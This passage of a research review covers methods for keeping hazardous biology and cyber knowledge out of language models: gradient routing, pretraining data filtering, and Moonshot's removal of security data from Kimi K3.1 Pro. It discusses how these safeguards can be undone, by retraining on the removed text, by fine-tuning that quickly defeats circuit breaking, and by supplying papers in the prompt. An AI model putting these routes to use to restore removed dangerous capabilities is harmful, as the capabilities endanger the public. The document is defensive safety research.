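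This tests resistance to someone with little data. Roland and colleagues expect that much more text or compute would restore part of the knowledge even in a filtered model. GRAM's resistance shows that removing a module comes close to never having trained on the field, but removal doesn't stop a well-equipped user from teaching the model the field again.

### From 50 million to 5 billion parameters

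Roland and colleagues repeated the experiment at seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and increased the training data in proportion. GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering at every size. As the models grew, the compute ratio for the removed fields fell, and retraining restored less of the lost performance. The researchers suggest that small models mostly learn general features of language from any text, whereas larger ones learn more facts that are found only in the specialist text.

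This trend is encouraging, because a method that worked only in small models would be of little use. But the two largest sizes, 2 and 5 billion parameters, had only one run each, compared with three at each smaller size. The trend also covers only models that kept virology and had cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp removed.

The retraining test also became weaker as the models grew, because its half a million tokens equalled about 22 per cent of each field's training text for the 50-million-parameter model but 0.2 per cent for the 5-billion-parameter model. The largest model would therefore have recovered less even if all the models were equally easy to retrain relative to what they had learned.

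Roland and colleagues point out in a summary of their work that larger models are still better at the removed fields in absolute terms, even though the ratio falls. The ratio falls because they are further behind a baseline that has also improved. The danger a model poses depends more on what it can still do than on how far it lags behind its unrestricted counterpart.

One result at 5 billion parameters is misleading. GRAM was meant to keep virology, but its ratio there rose well above the trend. In the smaller runs, the training code diluted the modules' updates with updates from general text, and the researchers compensated by using the sensitive text three or four times as often. They fixed the dilution for the largest run but did not reduce the extra text. They now think the corrected code would not need the extra text.

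### When half the labels are missing

Because real training data is rarely fully labelled, Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half of the data for a 400-million-parameter model. Filtering and LoRA treated the unlabelled text as general text, so half of the sensitive material was used to train the core. GRAM kept all its modules on for unlabelled text and updated the whole model.

With all the modules removed, GRAM's compute ratio on the sensitive fields was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA. Its ratio on general text was slightly lower, at 0.96 compared with 0.99. GRAM removed more sensitive knowledge than a filter that missed half of the sensitive text, even though GRAM also trained on that text and nothing blocked the updates to its core.

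Cloud and colleagues had seen the same kind of result in a small model trained on children's stories, and proposed an explanation they call absorption. Labelled text first gives the set-aside part some features that are useful for the whole field. When the model then trains on unlabelled text from that field, these features are active and help with the prediction. This makes the model's errors smaller, so training pushes the rest of the network less strongly to learn the same thing.

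If a model gives the correct next token a probability $p$, the gradient of the loss with respect to that token's score has size $1 - p$. Suppose the core model alone would give a virological term a probability of 0.3, and a removable virology module raises this to 0.9. The gradient on the term's score then shrinks from 0.7 to 0.1, so the core receives a much weaker signal to learn the term.

If this explanation is right, absorption should fail when the module doesn't take part in processing unlabelled text, because the module then cannot reduce the errors. Cloud and colleagues found this with DEMix, an older design that gives each field its own expert and runs only one expert at a time. Unlabelled text from the sensitive field went to the general expert, which learned it in full. Removing the sensitive field's expert made the model forget only when every text in that field had a label.

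### How well absorption is established

Cloud and colleagues also found that routing a few words can affect a broader subject. In a model with 303 million parameters, they confined what it learned from predicting the word "California" to a single entry in its activation lists. Words they had not routed, such as "Oregon", "Colorado" and "Texas", also became closely linked to that entry.

A test on virology gave a similar but less tidy result. In a model with 700 million parameters, Cloud and colleagues routed 20 common words such as "virus" and "vaccine" to a set-aside group of neurons. They deleted the group, repaired the model with a little general training and retrained it on two documents from the WMDP biology forget set. Its prediction error on other text from that set was still 0.182 above the original level, compared with 0.032 for general text. Excluding the 20 words lowered the biology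 figure only to 0.171, so the model had lost more than its ability to predict those words. But before the repair, the deletion had raised the error on general text more than the error on biology, so the model evidently relied on the deleted neurons for much besides virology.

Shilov and colleagues measured how much unlabelled knowledge leaks into the rest of the network. They trained models on stories in English and Spanish and tried to confine the Spanish to a removable part. In one run, 144 million Spanish tokens had no label. After they deleted the removable part, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model that had seen only 965,000 Spanish tokens, so less than 1 per cent of the unlabelled material had leaked. Across models with 8 to 64 million parameters, the larger ones leaked less.

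These figures probably overstate how well the method works. Deleting part of a model can make it assign extremely low probabilities to some words, which raises its error without removing much knowledge. Shilov and colleagues corrected for this in their main results but not in the leakage figures. Spanish is also easy to tell from English by vocabulary alone, whereas dangerous virology shares most of its terms with ordinary virology.

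Shilov and colleagues also measured the gradients directly, with no masking. Relative to the size of the weights, Spanish text produced much larger gradients in the set-aside weights than English text did, as expected if absorption occurs. But in the other weights, its gradients were almost as large as those from English text. They suggest that the direction of the gradients matters as well as their size, since very little Spanish had leaked in practice. They measured a finished model trained with perfect labels, so the test doesn't show absorption happening during training on unlabelled text.

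The benefit is fairly well supported. All three teams found that when labels are missing, models trained with gradient routing retain less of the targeted knowledge than models trained on filtered data, and the teams' models overlap little in size and training data. The explanation is less certain, and Roland and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested it directly.

It is also unclear whether knowledge from unlabelled text ends up in the right module. In their half-labelled test, Roland and colleagues removed all four modules together. Knowledge of virology could have spread into the cybersecurity module, which learned from every unlabelled text, without changing the result. A developer who wanted to offer a model with knowledge of cybersecurity but not virology would need to know whether this had happened.

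Their labels were also missing at random, while a real classifier makes systematic mistakes. It might miss every document that describes a dangerous method in everyday language. The module would then never receive labelled examples of such documents, and the features it learned from other documents might not be active on them. The experiments with "California" and the 20 virology words suggest that some absorption still occurs when labelling is uneven, but neither resembles labelling by a classifier that consistently misses one kind of document.

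### What the experiments leave open

The main results on selective gradient masking and GRAM are all measurements of prediction error. A higher error on virology text usually means the model knows less, and Shilov and colleagues checked that the increase was spread across many biology words rather than coming from a few extreme cases. But their models were too small to give meaningful scores on the WMDP benchmark, and Roland and colleagues did not use WMDP either. Neither experiment shows how well a model would answer a hazardous question after the deletion.

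Companies also train their models further before release, to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Roland and colleagues do not know whether this would preserve or erode the separation. If a company trained the whole model on helpful answers about biology, for instance, the core could learn some of what the module was meant to hold. The team lists instruction tuning as an open problem in its summary and notes that Anthropic, which provided computing power for the research, has not applied GRAM to its production models.

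Neither method can take knowledge out of a model that already has it. The developer has to choose the fields before training and can't add one later without starting again. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) avoids choosing fields by giving each of about six million Wikipedia articles its own combination of removable neurons. In its one-billion-parameter model, switching off an article's neurons had nearly the same effect as retraining without the article. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest gradient-routing runs so far, with 8 billion parameters in reinforcement learning and 32 billion in supervised fine-tuning. These runs start from existing models, but they confine only unwanted behaviour that arises in the new training.

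Entanglement remains the hardest limit. In the story experiments, Roland and colleagues varied how often text on a sensitive topic could change the core. The compute ratio on removed topics was 0.69 when such text could never change the core and 0.89 when it always could. The complete model's ratio on those topics also rose, from 0.88 to 1.04. Stronger isolation therefore made the complete model worse at those topics, and even full isolation did not remove what the core had learned from related stories. Cloud and colleagues likewise claim only that routing may improve the trade-off between losing dangerous knowledge and keeping benign knowledge.

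No one has used these methods to separate dangerous virology from ordinary virology. GRAM's virology module learned from virology papers in general, and Shilov and colleagues removed biology as a whole. A narrower module would need labels that distinguish dangerous passages from harmless ones in the same paper, and the core would still learn the surrounding science. A vaccine researcher who needs ordinary virology has to turn on the existing module, along with any dangerous knowledge it contains.

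## Whether removing knowledge removes the capability

A model that has never learned the correct dose of a drug can still state it if the user pastes the leaflet into the prompt, and it may be able to estimate the dose from similar drugs. For dangerous tasks too, general skill, reasoning and information in the prompt can make up for missing facts, so removing knowledge may reduce the capability much less than a test of the model's knowledge suggests.

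Models trained on filtered data are the best test of whether removing knowledge removes the capability. Their training data excluded most of the dangerous material, so they show roughly the most that editing a trained model could achieve.

### Training without the papers

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. One model was trained on all the data, and the others on versions from which a filter had removed most of the text related to biological threats.

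The filter first flags any document that contains at least two terms from a list of 6,178, which a language model extracted from papers in the WMDP biology forget set. In a test on labelled documents, this step flagged 98 per cent of those with relevant knowledge, but only 44 per cent of the documents it flagged were relevant. It was even less precise on web pages. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B checked about 75,000 flagged pages and classified only about one in nine as relevant.

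The strong filter removed every flagged document, or 8.4 per cent of the documents in the main training run. The weak filter did the same for most of training. For the last 50 billion tokens, which included many more scientific papers, it passed flagged documents to a classifier and kept those labelled harmless. Building and running the filter took less than 1 per cent as much computation as training.

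O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on WMDP biology in two ways. The first was ordinary multiple choice, excluding the 405 questions that three other models had all answered correctly from the options alone. The second measured the probability the model assigned to each option without showing it the others, and counted the most probable option as its answer.

| Training data | WMDP biology, multiple choice | WMDP biology, options rated separately | MMLU | Average of four general benchmarks |
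|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |

The filtered models did about as well as guessing when they rated each answer option separately, but they kept at least half of the unfiltered model's margin over guessing when they could compare the options. Some of that remaining margin may come from test-taking skill, and some may come from knowledge of ordinary biology, which is often enough to rule out a wrong answer.

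The filters had little effect on general ability, but the separate test of benign biology covered only school and college biology. O'Brien and colleagues left out medical genetics and virology because those subjects overlap too much with WMDP, but virology is where unlearning had done some of its worst damage.

### Further training and supplied text

O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models on the WMDP papers for up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after training. One such safeguard, circuit breaking, works much like RMU. It quickly stopped working even when the further training used only Wikipedia text. The same Wikipedia training left the filtered models' scores unchanged.

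Three hundred million tokens is about 1/1,800 of the original training data. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that a few thousand more training steps would cost little. They expect the shortage of good training text to be a greater obstacle, since the WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to make.

The filter offered no such protection when the missing information was in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had another language model write 1,000 questions based on abstracts from the forget set. Each question was meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. When given the abstracts, both the filtered models and the unfiltered one answered well.

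The test was deliberately easy. It shows that a filtered model can read, but not that it could find the relevant papers, recognise the unreliable ones and combine the rest into a plan. However, many models can now search the web, and filtering does much less to limit what users can learn from those models about published research.

Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models stopped them from using the abstracts. It worked where filtering alone had failed because it interferes with how the model processes hazardous text, wherever the text comes from. Circuit breaking would presumably also hinder a virologist who wanted a summary of a paper. No combination of safeguards withstood further training and supplied text at the same time.

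### Anthropic's filter

Anthropic got a smaller effect with a filter for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered and one on unfiltered data. Filtering lowered WMDP accuracy from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. Since guessing gives 25 per cent, this removed a third of the model's margin over guessing:

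$$\frac{33.7 - 30.8}{33.7 - 25} \approx 0.33.$$

Scores on the benign tests, which included MMLU chemistry and biology, did not drop significantly. But the unfiltered model was not far above guessing, so the experiment provides little evidence about a model that knows the subject well. In Roland and colleagues' experiments, filtering had a larger effect on larger models. Chen and colleagues did not test whether further training or information in the prompt would restore the lost performance.

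Their results also show how hard it is to judge a filter in advance. A prompted version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best classifier on their labelled test documents. But when they used it to double-check the documents that a smaller classifier had flagged, the resulting filter slightly raised accuracy on the weapons questions instead of lowering it. They suspect that the test documents, which a language model had written, were too unlike real training data.

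A more precise filter might cause less damage. *Deep Ignorance* and the Anthropic study removed whole documents, whereas *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that removing individual tokens reduces unwanted capabilities equally well while doing less harm to wanted ones.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and cyberattacks

Companies rarely publish how filtering affects their products. According to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), OpenAI has disclosed that it filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge from the training data of its 2025 open-weight model. But O'Brien and colleagues found no frontier developer that had explained precisely what it filtered or how it checked the results.

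The Chinese company Moonshot published a comparison in October 2026, when it launched Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model with nearly 3 trillion parameters (summarised in Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Moonshot reported that the model became steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as the later stages of training were scaled up. The company traced this to security-related text in the mid-training data, which a model sees after its initial training, and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. It removed both from the version it planned to release and kept the general coding tasks.

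Moonshot tested the effect on recently disclosed flaws in real software. In each task, the model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to take control of the program. A version trained with the security data solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks, and the released version solved 81.0 per cent. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3 per cent, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

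Removing the data reduced the new model's improvement on K3 from 57.2 to 47.7 percentage points, or by about a sixth. But the share of tasks the model failed doubled, from 9.5 to 19 per cent. The gap might be wider on a harder test, because scores near 100 per cent leave little room for differences to show.

Moonshot wanted only to avoid releasing open weights that "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", as quoted in AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7 per cent on Moonshot's test, so the removal put K3.1 Pro below a competitor.

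The released model, K3.1 Pro, is still a capable attacker. The British government's AI Security Institute tested it on three new cyber ranges, simulated networks where a model must carry out an attack in many steps. It matched Claude Mythos 5, which was at the frontier of closed models in June 2026 (AI Security Institute, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). No open-weight model had reached that level before.

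### General skill or leftover data

One explanation for the high score is that hacking is mostly programming. To exploit a flaw, a model has to read unfamiliar code, work out what it does, try something and learn from the error. A model trained to fix bugs practises all of this. Moonshot's test also supplies the code and a hint, so missing facts matter less. In this respect it resembles the open-book test in *Deep Ignorance*.

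O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in only a small share of the training documents. Much of hazardous virology is knowledge of this kind. Exploiting software also takes some precise knowledge, but a model learns the underlying skills from code in general, which a developer can't remove from the training data without ruining the product.

The other explanation is that plenty of security knowledge remained in the model. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as "a post-trained version of Kimi K3", so it inherited whatever K3 had learned about security. The filter may also have missed relevant material in the later training stages, since ordinary code collections contain bug reports and security fixes. Maier notes that the launch post gives no information on the training data, so readers cannot judge how thorough the filter was.

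Kimi K3 is some evidence against the idea that general coding skill is enough for hacking. On Moonshot's benchmark of long coding projects, K3 scored 55.95 per cent and K3.1 Pro scored 61.2 per cent, a gain of about 5 points. On the exploitation test, the gain was nearly 48 points. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that K3 scored 32.2 per cent in a British and American evaluation of cyberattack ability, while leading US models averaged 76.2 per cent. If hacking required only general coding skill, the two kinds of score should rise together. Something more specific to security may therefore have survived the removal.

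However, a small improvement in reliability can have a large effect on long tasks. Suppose an attack takes 20 steps and fails if any step fails. Raising the success rate of each step from 94.6 to 99 per cent raises the success rate of the whole attack from about 33 to 82 per cent. A model that became only slightly more careful and persistent could show a jump like K3.1 Pro's without learning anything new about security.

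The published evidence can't settle the question, because it covers only one filter applied to the later stages of training. A better experiment would train several models from the start, each with a stricter filter than the last, and test them on security facts, exploitation tasks and general coding. If exploitation scores levelled off while knowledge of security facts kept falling, the remaining ability would come from general skill. If both kept falling while general coding held steady, the weaker filters would have missed some relevant material. The experiment would be affordable with small models, but they might not be able to carry out the attacks even without filtering.

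### What multiple-choice scores measure

The biology experiments tested whether models know facts, while Moonshot tested whether its model could complete a task, so these results don't show that filtering works for biology but not for cyberattacks. A filtered model might also do well on a practical biology task, particularly if it could consult papers, and Moonshot's removal might have had a larger effect on multiple-choice questions about security. The models also differed enormously in size, and the filters covered different stages of training.

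O'Brien and colleagues state that WMDP's biology questions do not measure a model's ability to assist with a biological attack, which may also require interpreting images and using tools. A high score shows that a model can recognise correct statements about the subject, but not that it could guide a novice through laboratory work or identify why an experiment had failed. A low score is somewhat more informative, because a model that can't recognise a fact is unlikely to produce it unprompted. But as the test with abstracts showed, the same model may use the fact competently once someone supplies it.

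The scores also depend on how easy the answers are to guess. On the 405 questions that other models could answer from the options alone, the weakly filtered model scored 56.8 per cent, compared with 33.9 per cent on the rest. Unfamiliarity with the multiple-choice format does not explain the filtered model's low scores. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered and unfiltered models extra practice on multiple-choice questions from other subjects, both improved by only about 2 percentage points.

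Across all the WMDP biology questions, the two filtered models scored 40 and 41 per cent. These results cast doubt on a common standard in unlearning research, which counts a score of 25 per cent, the level expected from guessing, as success. A model that had lost only the hazardous facts should score higher than that, because it would still know ordinary biology and how to pick a likely option. In *CRISP*, both RMU and the new method left Llama-3.1-8B below 35 per cent. Llama is stronger than the models O’Brien and colleagues trained, so it would probably have scored above 40 per cent if it had never seen the hazardous papers. The edits may have lowered its score further by disrupting its ability to answer any questions on the subject.

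Neither of the biology filtering experiments tested the capability directly. A direct test would have to compare how much filtered and unfiltered models help people with harmless practical tasks that require similar skills.
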